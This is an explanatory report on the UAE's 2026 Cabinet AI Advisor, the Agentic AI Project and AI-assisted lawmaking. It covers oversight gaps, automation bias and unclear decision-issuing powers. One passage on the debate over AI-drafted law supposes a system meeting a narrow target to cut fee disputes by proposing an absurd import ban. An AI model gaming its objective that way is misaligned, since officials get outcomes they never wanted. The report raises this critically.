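# The UAE's AI advisers to ministers and its plan for agentic AI in government

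## What did the UAE announce in September 2026?

In September 2026, the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) introduced the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised AI advisers. The system is meant to assess proposals that come before ministers, make recommendations on them and follow up the decisions. It is part of the Agentic AI Project, a larger federal programme to move half of government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI uses data and software tools to carry out tasks with several steps, rather than only answering a single request.

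On 2 September the Cabinet approved and launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. On 9 September a smaller ministerial body reviewed the second phase of the Agentic AI Project.

### The two meetings

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the Prime Minister, chaired the Cabinet meeting at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, says that ministers approved the "launch and rollout" of the system. For each subject on the Cabinet's agenda, the AI advisers are to estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend a course of action. Sheikh Mohammed said the system would also work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions.

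Ministers also approved a system for issuing Cabinet decisions, "supported by agentic AI technologies" and by the Cabinet AI Advisor. It is meant to keep government work going without interruption and to ensure that decisions come quickly. The advisers study a proposal before ministers decide on it, while this system is for issuing the decision afterward. The statement of 2 September does not specify which steps the AI would take and which a minister would.

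Both items were part of a long agenda. The same meeting also adopted rules for self-driving vehicles, extended an AI curriculum to all public and private schools, and approved an ecotourism policy.

The Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, chaired by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy prime minister, met on 9 September. According to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), the council discussed the results of the first phase of the Agentic AI Project. In that phase, federal bodies trained staff, surveyed their services, operations and tasks, and decided which to convert first. In the next phase, they are to launch the projects they have proposed. The council also reviewed the project's strategy, plans for FedAI (a shared technical platform for federal bodies), a laboratory for testing agentic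 AI on public services, and competitions in which employees would develop solutions.

The council reviewed all of this on 9 September. Middle East AI News, a newsletter that uses AI in its writing and editing, reported that the council had "cleared" the project to move into implementation, but the official text contains no such decision. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reported that the Cabinet formally approved the strategy and FedAI on 25 November. So 9 September marks the point when the project moved from assessment to building, but the council did not authorise the strategy that day.

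### The project dates from April

Sheikh Mohammed had already announced the 50% target on 23 April 2026, after a Cabinet meeting described in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He also set the two-year limit then, gave Sheikh Mansour oversight, and put a taskforce led by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, in charge of execution.

At the September meeting, Sheikh Mohammed told his teams that "we have launched the largest transformation project for government services", and a reader who saw this beside the news of the Cabinet AI Advisor could easily mistake the two for one launch. The next day, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعيد رسم ملامح العمل الحكومي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) described the country as entering a new stage with the start of implementation, and restated the target without its April date. *32 مساعداً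 للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), from the Emirati outlet 24, traced the project to May, which was when the Cabinet assigned the work. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* records that the Cabinet set out the role of each ministry and federal body, approved the first list of services to convert and adopted a training programme for 80,000 employees.

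The two-year deadline counts from 23 April 2026, so it falls in April 2028. *Agentic AI for Government Services* (UAE Government, 2026), a page on the government's public portal, also gives 2028 as the target year. In October the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, spoke of the coming two years (Khalil, *عمر العلماء*, 2026). Taken literally, that would extend the deadline by six months, but he was more probably repeating the project's usual wording than changing the date.

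The federal target can also be confused with a similar programme in Dubai. The emirate's Crown Prince has started an initiative to move its private companies to agentic AI, also within two years, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. This initiative does not count towards the federal target.

### How the UAE is governed

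The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has a hereditary ruler and its own government. Six of them formed the state in December 1971, and Ras Al Khaimah joined a few weeks later. The seven rulers make up the Federal Supreme Council, the country's highest authority, which elects one of them President for a five-year term. It has always chosen the Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, which has most of the country's oil. The UAE has no political parties.

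Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan has been President since 2022. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid is Prime Minister, Vice President and Ruler of Dubai. Their names are easily confused, and both men appear in almost every announcement about the project. The project follows the President's directives, and the Prime Minister chairs the Cabinet and makes most of the announcements. Sheikh Mansour, who oversees the project, is the President's brother.

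The Cabinet consists of the Prime Minister, his deputies and the ministers. It runs the federal administration, drafts federal laws and issues the regulations that put them into effect. The council that met on 9 September ranks below the Cabinet. It was called the Ministerial Development Council until April, when it was renamed five days after the launch of the Agentic AI Project. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, the council reviews the policies, laws and strategies that federal bodies submit and makes recommendations to the Cabinet. It also supervises the spread of AI through federal work. The council, like the Cabinet, will use the Cabinet AI Advisor, so the AI can analyse a proposal when the council examines it and again when the Cabinet takes it up.

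The Agentic AI Project covers only the federal government's ministries, authorities and other bodies, known as federal entities. The constitution reserves certain matters for the federation, including foreign affairs, defence and nationality, and leaves the rest to the emirates. A company in Dubai therefore pays its corporate tax to a federal authority but gets a building permit from Dubai Municipality. In 2025, federal entities offered 1,633 digital services and handled more than 308 million digital transactions, according to figures the Cabinet reviewed on 2 September.

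The UAE's closest equivalent to a parliament is the Federal National Council, whose powers are mostly advisory. The rulers appoint half of its 40 members, and citizens whom the authorities have placed on the electoral roll elect the other half. The council debates federal bills and the budget, and it can propose amendments and question ministers. It cannot vote a government out of office. Nor can it block a law, since the President can issue one over its objections if the Supreme Council agrees. The UAE therefore has no elected legislature that could veto a bad recommendation the Cabinet had missed, so much more depends on the checks that ministers and their staff make.

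### What makes AI agentic

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on a government website how to renew her driving licence. It lists an eye test, payment of any outstanding fines and a fee, and gives her a link to the form. She then has to book the test, look up the fines and fill in the form herself, and come back a week later to check on her application.

Given the same request, an AI agent could look up the expiry date, find the result of a recent eye test in the health records it has permission to read, check for fines, fill in the form, and ask her to confirm the details and pay. Then it would submit the application, watch for a reply and tell her if an official wanted another document. This is close to the portal's definition of agentic AI as AI that can understand requests, analyse information and carry out tasks on a person's behalf, deciding the steps and using the tools available.

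The same contrast applies to the work of ministers. Sami Abdulnour, an AI specialist, said in an interview with 24 that conventional tools usually respond to a particular request, such as summarising a document, then stop. An agentic system could treat a draft policy as a chain of tasks: gather information, compare the draft with existing laws, analyse the alternatives and their effects, and recommend one with supporting evidence. In Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026), Mohammed Al Ketbi, a member of a national programme for Emirati experts, said such a system can also monitor what happens after the decision, identify delays and risks, and flag when further action may be necessary.

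If the chatbot lists the wrong form, the applicant may notice before she sends it, but the agent may already have sent the wrong form by the time she notices. Agents usually need a limit on what they may do unasked, such as the request for confirmation before payment in the licence example. As officials describe it, the Cabinet AI Advisor has a similar limit, because it makes recommendations and ministers decide. How firm that limit is will depend partly on the separate system for issuing decisions.

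### "Agentic", "assisting" and "self-executing"

The official English and Arabic terms for the project suggest quite different things. The English term is "agentic AI", while the Arabic is *al-dhaka al-istinai al-musaid*, literally "assisting artificial intelligence". The two are meant as equivalents. Al Ittihad's *حكومة الإمارات تعقد ورشة حول تطبيق الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026) prints the Arabic phrase and the English words "Agentic AI" side by side in its headline. Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which carries the Arabic text on the meeting of 9 September, has "assisting" wherever the English text has "agentic".

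The Arabic term describes an assistant, which helps somebody else to act, while other descriptions emphasize what the machine does by itself. The article that Al Bayan published on 3 September called the models "assisting" and, in the same phrase, "self-executing and self-leading". The announcement of the Dubai initiative also uses those English words, to define agentic AI. Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026), a report from the day of the April launch, uses the terms "self-executing AI" and agentic AI together. In October, Al Olama used the Arabic for "AI agents", which is the closest of these expressions to the English term.

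Officials have also emphasised both autonomy and human control. In April Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models can already "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", and he presented the project as one of "autonomous execution and decision-making". By August the emphasis had shifted towards human control, at least for policy work. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported a workshop at which Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, stated the principle "Human leads, AI enables". These statements need not conflict, since a government could let software renew licences unaided while keeping laws and budgets in human hands. But none of the labels shows how much a particular system may do alone, which depends on which records it can read, which actions it can complete, and where a person must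 approve.

Reports use different names for the same 32 components of the Cabinet AI Advisor. The official English calls them "AI advisors", and Al Bayan also calls them advisers. Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026) calls them "specialised AI assistants", and 24's headline also uses "assistants". The Arabic *musaid* can be either the adjective "assisting" or the noun "assistant", which probably explains some of the variation.

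### Chronology, April to November 2026

- 23 April: Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces the Agentic AI Project and its two-year target.
- 28 April: The Ministerial Development Council becomes the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development.
- 18 May: The Cabinet assigns roles to federal entities and approves the first list of services and the training programme.
- 20 May: More than 400 ministers, officials and others attend the Agentic AI Retreat, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026).
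- June: Fifty federal entities begin 90-day sprints to build their own AI agents, according to Middle East AI News.
- 10 June: Al Ittihad reports a workshop on services and operations for more than 300 officials and specialists.
- 1 July: Aletihad's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026) reports a council review of federal plans and projects.
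- 10 August: ANI reports the workshop that opened the project's strategic track, on policy and foresight.
- 2 September: The Cabinet approves and launches the Cabinet AI Advisor.
- 9 September: The Ministerial Council reviews the project's second phase.
- 14 October: Khalil reports Al Olama's restatement of the 50% target for federal services.
- 23 November: Al Gergawi presents Mira, an AI assistant for public services, as Al Nowais (2026), in *UAE unveils government AI assistant called Mira to boost public services*, reports.
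- 25 November: The Cabinet approves the project's strategy and FedAI, and reviews the plan to open Mira to the public from March 2027.
- 27 November: Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 partners have joined the project.

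## How is the Cabinet AI Advisor meant to work?

Almost everything known about how the Cabinet AI Advisor is meant to analyse proposals and follow up on decisions comes from one government statement, published in English by Dubai Media Office and in a somewhat fuller Arabic version in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يوجه 3 رسائل رئيسية لفرق العمل* (2026).

### From proposal to follow-up

The process starts when a draft law, policy, strategy, programme or smaller initiative comes before the Cabinet or the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. On 2 September, for example, besides the items on self-driving vehicles and ecotourism, ministers approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements and memoranda, reconstituted the board of the Federal Geographic Information Centre, and agreed that the UAE should join the African Diamond Producers Association as an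 observer. One stated purpose of the new system is to speed up the study of such files.

The 32 AI advisers then estimate the proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects. It is unclear how they share this work. In the Arabic text, Sheikh Mohammed called them specialists in analysing policies, legislation, strategies and regulations, which suggests a division by type of document. The detailed description in the same text lists the four kinds of effect, which suggests a division by subject. Sami Abdulnour, the AI specialist who spoke to 24, thought the work could be split by subject. Some advisers would look at cost, the budget and revenue, and others at growth, investment, competitiveness and jobs. Others would look at families and quality of life, or the environment and the country's climate goals. Officials have not confirmed that the work is divided this way.

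The system also compares the proposal with practice abroad. In the Arabic text, but not the English, the advisers are also to consider the results of foreign practices, which are much harder to assess. The system can learn with one search that another country charges a certain fee, but to learn whether the fee worked, it needs evaluations, which may not exist or may contradict one another. Comparing the proposal with national priorities is also difficult, because although the priorities are easy to find in government strategies, a proposal often serves one while hindering another.

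According to tbreak's *UAE Cabinet AI Advisor* (2026), the system will also connect new subjects to relevant past Cabinet decisions and present a final recommendation on each. The site took this from a newspaper report that cited the state news agency WAM, but neither version of the official statement mentions past decisions. If the detail is right, this could be one of the system's more useful functions, because a minister considering a new fee would want to know if the Cabinet had already rejected a similar one.

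The recommendations must draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". A closed list keeps out planted web pages and dubious statistics, and makes it easier for a minister's staff to trace a figure to its source. But whoever draws up the list also shapes the advice. If the list consists mostly of ministries' own data and reports, the system will tend to confirm what the ministries already believe. Officials have not said who approves the sources or whether ministers can see the list.

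The statement also says that the system must protect the confidentiality of matters before the Cabinet and meet the cybersecurity standards that the UAE has adopted. Software that reads unpublished laws needs both safeguards, but neither makes its advice more likely to be correct.

The round-the-clock follow-up begins once ministers have decided. Ministers already review results from time to time. On 2 September, for example, they reviewed a 2022–2030 strategy against desertification and learned that the country now had 55 nature reserves and had rehabilitated about 4,900 hectares of land. Continuous follow-up would presumably give them such figures sooner and warn them of delays. The statement gives no details of the method. The system might compare a ministry's reports with its deadlines, send reminders, or read the ministry's data directly, and each would require a different level of access.

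### An invented example: a recycling fee

The following case, including the proposal and all its figures for the UAE, is invented. It shows what the steps would involve for a fairly ordinary measure.

A ministry wants importers to pay 20 dirhams (about $5) on every new refrigerator, washing machine and air conditioner, and plans to spend the money on recycling old ones. The country imports 2 million of these appliances each year, according to customs records. The ministry submits its draft, and the Cabinet AI Advisor analyses it before the ministers meet.

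The financial estimate starts with 2 million imported appliances at 20 dirhams each, which comes to 40 million dirhams a year. But traders in the UAE send many imported goods on to other countries. If they re-export 800,000 of the appliances and the ministry refunds the fee on those, the remaining 1.2 million bring in 24 million dirhams, before the cost of collection. A system with the import records but not the re-export records would overstate the revenue by two thirds. The economic and environmental estimates would probably start from the same 2 million, so several advisers could make the same mistake and appear to confirm one another.

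The economic analysis would have to predict whether importers would raise their prices, and whether traders would move their business to a port in another country if the refund came late. On the social side, the 20-dirham fee adds 2.5% to the price of an 800-dirham refrigerator but only 0.5% to the price of a 4,000-dirham one, so it is proportionally higher for people who buy cheap models. To estimate the environmental benefit, the system would need data on how many old appliances now end up in landfill and how many the recycling plants could handle.

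Other countries charge for appliance recycling in at least two ways. Swiss buyers pay when they buy an appliance, while Japanese owners pay when they get rid of a large one. Unlike a charge at purchase, a charge at disposal gives people a reason to dump the appliance instead. The system would miss this difference if it collected only the size of the fees abroad, so the Arabic text's mention of results matters.

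| Part of the analysis | Data it would need | What ministers would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Imports and re-exports of each appliance, cost of collection | Whether the revenue justifies a new charge |
| Economic | Prices, profit margins, trade through competing ports | Whether to refund re-exporters, and how quickly |
| Social | Household incomes, sales of cheap and expensive models | Whether to exempt the cheapest appliances |
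| Environmental | Appliances recycled, buried and dumped, capacity of recycling plants | How much cleaner disposal is worth |
| Foreign practice | Fees abroad and evaluations of their effects | Whether the same results are likely in the UAE |
| National priorities | Government strategies on waste, trade and living costs | Which goal comes first when two conflict |

The parts of the analysis now conflict. Revenue would be highest with a fee on every appliance, trade would suffer least with a generous refund, and poorer households would do best with an exemption for cheap models. To make one recommendation, the system has to give each consideration a weight. Choosing the weights is a political judgement, even if the result may look like a calculation, and a minister who sees only the final recommendation will not know that this judgement has been made.

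Suppose the system recommends the fee with a refund but no exemption. Before the meeting, the finance minister's staff could compare the import figure with the re-export records. At the meeting, another minister could ask how exempting the cheapest refrigerators would change the estimates, and could argue for that exemption despite the recommendation. The ministers would then approve, amend or reject the fee. Keeping the plan confidential until they announced it would help stop importers from stockpiling refrigerators before the fee took effect.

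Six months later the fee has brought in 8 million dirhams, against an expected 12 million. The system could flag the shortfall as soon as the figures arrived, but the figures would not show the cause. People may be buying fewer appliances, importers may be claiming refunds on goods that never left the country, or a customs office may be late with its reports. Somebody in the ministry would have to find out which, and a change to the fee would go back to the ministers.

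### What Emirati experts said

On 11 September WAM published the views of three Emirati AI specialists on the new system, and Al Bayan carried the article. Yasser Al Shehhi, who works on AI strategy across sectors, was most interested in the links between them. He said that government decisions rarely affect only one sector, and that a transport policy can also affect the economy, infrastructure, sustainability and society. He said AI could help connect these effects and give decision-makers a fuller picture in time to use it.

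Mohammed Al Ketbi put more emphasis on what happens after a decision. He thought a decision should be judged more by how far it achieves the intended results than by the fact that a government took it. He expected agentic AI to narrow the gap between decisions and results by tracking progress. The desertification figures show how difficult that may be. A system can easily count reserves and tagged trees, but it is harder to establish how much desertification they have prevented.

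Sultan Al Raeesi, whose field is AI policy and regulation, praised the UAE for taking AI from services and routine operations into the core of policymaking. He was the only one of the three to attach a condition, saying that AI's growing role in policy must come with clear governance, particularly on transparency, verification and accountability. He did not say whether the Cabinet AI Advisor already met that condition.

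All three belong to the National Experts Program, a government scheme, and a state agency published their comments, so these are not independent assessments. None of the three described having used the system. Their remarks explain why the government finds the idea attractive but give no evidence of how well the system performs. The article also stressed that the system would support ministers without replacing people in making decisions.

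In his interview with 24, Abdulnour said that a file may now pass from one team to the next, whereas the AI advisers could do the analyses simultaneously, leaving officials more time to discuss the options. He said people would still have to verify the inputs, judge the political, ethical and social aspects, balance the priorities and answer for the final decision.

That long list limits the gain in speed. If the system analyses the recycling fee in an hour but the ministry's staff need a week to check the figures, the Cabinet saves less time than it appears to. The Cabinet saves the whole week only if staff skip the checks, which people tend to do when a machine's advice looks competent. This is known as automation bias.

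### The system for issuing Cabinet decisions

The system for issuing Cabinet decisions, also approved on 2 September, gets one sentence in each version of the statement. In the English version, the system is "within a governed framework" and is meant "to ensure work continuity and a swift decision-making". That wording could describe anything from a drafting tool to software that issues decisions itself.

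The Arabic word for "system" here is *nizam*, which can mean either a technical system or a set of rules. The Cabinet may therefore have approved software, rules of procedure for issuing its decisions, or both. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026), a press report from the same day, uses "government systems" for the plural of *nizam* when describing what the AI assistants analyse, and "regulations" for the same plural a few paragraphs later. The grammar of the Arabic sentence attaches "supported by agentic AI" to the governance framework, not to the *nizam*. This fits a set of rules slightly better, but a word ending in a press statement is weak evidence.

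"Work continuity" is also clearer in Arabic, where the phrase is close to the standard term for business continuity. That term refers to the plans that keep an organisation running through a crisis or other interruption.

The most modest interpretation is that AI would help with drafting. After ministers agree on a measure, somebody has to write the decision, check it against existing law and send it to the entities that must carry it out. AI could speed up all of this, and the UAE had already begun to use it in preparing legislation. The cautious word "supported" fits this role, but the aim of continuity fits it less well, because few new decisions need drafting when the Cabinet is not meeting.

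Approval between meetings would explain that aim better. Ministers would receive a file with the Cabinet AI Advisor's analysis and recommendation, and would give or refuse approval without meeting. The meeting on 2 September opened a new "government season", so it evidently followed a break. Announcing the Cabinet AI Advisor that day, Sheikh Mohammed said that the government does not stop and that "its decisions are continuous". Ministers also chose readiness and resilience as the theme of the government's annual meetings in November. Some Cabinet business, such as the observer's seat at the diamond association, needs formal approval but probably little discussion.

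This interpretation has problems too. Neither version of the statement mentions approval outside meetings. Other governments let ministers approve papers in writing without AI, so AI would add only the analysis and perhaps some of the administration. The constitution also requires a majority of the Cabinet for a decision, with the Prime Minister's side prevailing in a tie, so any such procedure would still have to establish each minister's position.

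The most far-reaching possibility is that software would issue some decisions by itself, within limits that ministers set in advance. The government's descriptions of the Agentic AI Project give this some support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of AI integration* describes the aim as models "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently", and Sheikh Mohammed used similar language in April. But those statements concern the processes and services of federal entities, and automating a service such as trade licence renewal is very different from automating Cabinet decisions.

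The best evidence against automatic issue is a remark by the Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, she said that AI may inform decisions but that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). She said this more than seven months before the Cabinet approved the new system, so it does not prove what the system does. But her remark makes it unlikely that the Cabinet would have handed over such a power in one sentence of a long statement.

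On balance, the published wording best fits a system in which ministers approve decisions between meetings, with some help from the AI in drafting. Automatic issuing of decisions is the least likely of the three readings, though the sentence does not exclude it for minor matters. Much would depend on what happens when a minister does not respond, which the government has not explained. If a decision takes effect unless somebody objects by a deadline, ministers formally keep their authority, but an AI recommendation could become a Cabinet decision without any of them having read it.

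### What officials have not disclosed

The September statement does not name the AI models behind the Cabinet AI Advisor or the company or government body that supplied it. Microsoft and the company Inception42 are bringing UAE agents into Microsoft's office software, but tbreak pointed out that this project is separate from the Cabinet's system. If all 32 advisers run on the same model, they may share its weaknesses, so a minister should not treat agreement among them as many independent opinions.

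The government also has not explained how the 32 divide the work or what happens when they disagree. In the recycling fee example, the system could show ministers the conflict between revenue and the cost to poorer households, or it could resolve that conflict internally and present only the outcome. If ministers saw only the outcome, they would have to reconstruct the conflict themselves before they could make a real choice.

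There are no published test results for the system. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System* presents it as an extension of the UAE's 2025 trials of AI in lawmaking and repeats a figure from that work, a gain of up to 70% in the speed of making laws. The official statement does not make this connection, and a gain in lawmaking speed would be little evidence of the quality of the system's advice. A more relevant test would be to give the system old proposals, withhold their known results, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Officials could also ask experienced civil servants to assess the same proposals and compare their advice with the system's.

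It is also unclear how the Cabinet AI Advisor relates to the National Artificial Intelligence System. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that this system would become an advisory member of the Cabinet in January 2026. The September statement does not mention the system. The Cabinet AI Advisor may be the same system under a new name, a part of it, or a replacement.

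Officials have not said whether the government will keep a record of the advice, or whether anyone outside it will see that record. The constitution makes the Cabinet's deliberations secret, so the government would probably have to make a deliberate decision to publish the record. Even a confidential record would be useful if it contained the recommendation, the sources behind it, the version of the model and what ministers did in response. Without such a record, nobody could establish later whether a bad decision had followed the AI's advice or gone against it, which would make it harder to decide who was legally responsible.

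### Use since September

According to the Arabic statement, the Cabinet approved the launch of the system and the start of its use, so it may have been working since 2 September. The Ministerial Council, the other body that is to use it, met one week later. Al Bayan reported that the council went through Cabinet decisions on health care and the genome, commercial companies, cooperatives, telemarketing, food safety and tax. The advisers are supposed to analyse subjects like these, but the official account of the meeting does not mention the advisers.

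The council met again during the government's annual meetings in November to review the progress of government initiatives, according to Emarat Al Youm. When the Cabinet met on 25 November, FedAI was the main news in The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). By early December there seemed to be no public account of the Cabinet AI Advisor working on a particular proposal, making a recommendation, or having one accepted or rejected by a minister. Because Cabinet business is secret, ministers could be consulting it every day or hardly at all without any public sign of it.

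## How did AI enter UAE lawmaking and the Cabinet?

In 2017 the UAE adopted an AI strategy that runs to 2031 and appointed Omar Al Olama as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, the world's first minister with that title. In 2020 it added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio. In 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office, according to the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*. That office is part of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, whose minister, Mohammad Al Gergawi, now leads the Agentic AI Project's taskforce.

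In June 2024, the Cabinet approved a charter of 12 principles for developing and using AI, Dubai Media Office reported. Ten months later, the Cabinet announced that AI would help make the country's laws.

### Regulatory intelligence

On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved a system for what it calls regulatory intelligence, and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office in its General Secretariat to lead the work. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system is to track daily how laws affect people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments.

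All of this depends on a single database of federal and local laws, court rulings, government procedures and public services. Part of it already existed in the government's online legislation platform, which holds more than 2,500 laws and regulations and receives about a million visits a month, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet, reviews national achievements*. The new database would also cover the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial zones with their own commercial laws and courts.

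The system also has to link each law to the rulings that interpret it and the services that apply it, which is harder than collecting the texts. Suppose the invented recycling fee law has been in force for a year and charges the fee on "refrigerators". An importer of portable cool boxes refuses to pay, and a court agrees with him. Another court rules against a second importer, and customs officers at two ports follow different practices.

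An ordinary legal database would contain the law and perhaps both rulings. A system that also had the customs procedures and payment records could trace the dispute to one undefined word. It could then look up other countries' definitions and draft one. Officials would have to choose between sending guidance to customs officers and amending the law. The government's plan allows for both, as Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* explains.

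The system is also meant to track new legislation abroad and assess whether it is relevant to the UAE. Sheikh Mohammed said it would be linked to leading research centres around the world, and that the UAE would adapt the best foreign policies to its own circumstances.

In January 2026 the government published a white paper on the system at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Cabinet's General Secretariat wrote it with Presight, an Emirati AI company, and the consultancy PwC. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) summarises the paper's main idea, a "digital twin" of the country's regulations. Engineers use the term for a software copy of a real object, such as a jet engine, that they update with live data and use to test changes. The UAE's copy would contain its laws and data on how they operate, and officials would use it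 to simulate how an amendment would affect the economy and society.

Unlike a jet engine, which obeys known physics, companies and families can respond to a law in unexpected ways. The system may become good at finding articles that contradict each other, since both are in the text, but its forecasts of an amendment's economic effects deserve much less confidence.

In a 2025 speech reported by Khaleej Times (2025), Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, gave a wider list of uses that included finding gaps, speeding up drafting and "real-time enforcement" of laws. Enforcement would take the system well beyond advising lawmakers, because it directly affects people and companies.

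Al Hammadi said at Davos that the government was still developing the system, according to the UAE Cabinet. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public example of a law or amendment that had started as one of the system's proposals.

### Does AI make lawmaking 70% faster?

In April 2025, the government announced that the system "will accelerate the legislative process by up to 70 percent", with AI tools reducing the time and effort needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. This was a forecast of the maximum gain, made on the day the Cabinet approved the system.

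It is also unclear what the 70% measures. The radio station Dubai Eye (2025) reported that the aim was to cut the time the process takes by up to 70%, a much bigger gain than a 70% increase in speed. If a law now takes 200 days, a 70% increase in speed would reduce that to about 118 days, while a 70% cut in time would reduce it to 60.

Suppose that research, drafting and evaluation take 140 of those 200 days, and the ministers, the Federal National Council and the President take the other 60. AI could cut the total to 60 days without hurrying any of them only if it did all the preparatory work instantly. Cutting the total to 118 days would mean saving 82 of the 140 days, which is ambitious but conceivable. These numbers are invented, but the government has not published real ones for either the old process or the new.

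Press reports distorted the claim further. Pakistan's Express Tribune reported in *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) that officials expected the system to automate 70% of lawmaking. In June 2025, about two months after the Cabinet approved the system, Middle East AI News reported that it had already made lawmaking 70% faster in successful trials. The government's announcements mention no such trials, and it has published no measured result.

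A useful measurement would compare how long similar laws took before and after the system came into use. It would also count how many soon needed correcting, because fixing a badly drafted law can take more time than the faster drafting saved.

Slow lawmaking does not seem to have been the UAE's main problem. According to Arab News' *UAE outlines approach to AI governance amid regulation debate*, Al Hammadi said at Davos that the country had changed 90% of its laws in four years, and that this work had led to the effort to develop an AI model for drafting. After so many changes, old and new laws are likely to contradict each other in places. One of the white paper's principles seems to reflect this problem, since it puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of faster law. Coherence is a better reason for the system than the 70% gain in speed, though it attracted far less attention.

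### The debate on AI-drafted law

In the week after the announcement, the Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) quoted four academics on the plan. Rony Medaglia, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, thought the UAE wanted to turn AI into "some sort of co-legislator" and called the plan very bold. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute knew of dozens of smaller uses of AI in legislation but no similar plan elsewhere.

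Other commentators were less surprised. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* described the UAE as following other countries that already used AI to write legislation. But Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford, told the Financial Times that the UAE was going beyond categorising and drafting, by using AI to predict which legal changes the country will need. He also thought the plan might save money, because governments often pay law firms to review legislation.

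Straub's main objection was that AI models "continue to hallucinate", presenting false information as fact, and that people could not trust them. AI has become much more capable since he said this in April 2025, so his warning needs testing against current systems.

Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, warned that AI could propose something that makes sense to a machine but would make no sense in a human society. Better models may not solve this problem. For example, a system told to reduce disputes over the recycling fee might propose a ban on importing cool boxes. The ban would end the disputes and meet the target, and the system would have made no factual errors. Officials would have to notice that the target left out most of what they cared about.

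The researchers also worried that users might not understand how the system reached its proposals, that its training data could bias it, and that it might not interpret laws as people do. The last concern is especially important for a system that looks for contradictions, because two articles can appear to conflict even when judges all read one as an exception to the other.

Officials have replied mainly by promising human control. At Davos, Al Hammadi said the system would follow clear legal procedures under full human oversight, and the government would train lawyers and legislators to work with it. Under the white paper's framework, called Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop, AI assists legislators and people decide at every critical point. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, took this to suggest audit trails, risk reviews and "kill switches" for stopping the system. A legal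 practitioner writing on Mondaq, a site for law firms' commentary, described human lawmakers as the "sovereign editors" of what the AI produces.

These promises address Medaglia's point about a co-legislator, because people would keep the authority to make law. They are a weaker answer to Straub and De Vos, because somebody would still have to spot false statements and absurd proposals, which could be a lot of work. If the system suggested one change a year to each of the 2,500 laws and regulations on the government's platform, officials would have about ten proposals to review every working day.

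### What happened to the National Artificial Intelligence System?

In June 2025, two months after creating the Regulatory Intelligence Office, the government announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an "advisory member" of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system would analyse their decisions in real time and give technical advice. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* reproduces the announcement, which was part of a short statement on the reshuffle.

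MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that specialises in AI, had already added an AI observer to its board, according to the Financial Times.

The statement did not explain what membership would involve. *The UAE has much to gain from an AI-enabled government adviser* (2025), an opinion article in The National, said the system would neither vote nor replace ministers. The article was enthusiastic, but much of its evidence came from business, including a Chinese games company whose shares rose 10% after it appointed an AI chief executive. A rise in share price is weak evidence of the quality of advice a minister would get.

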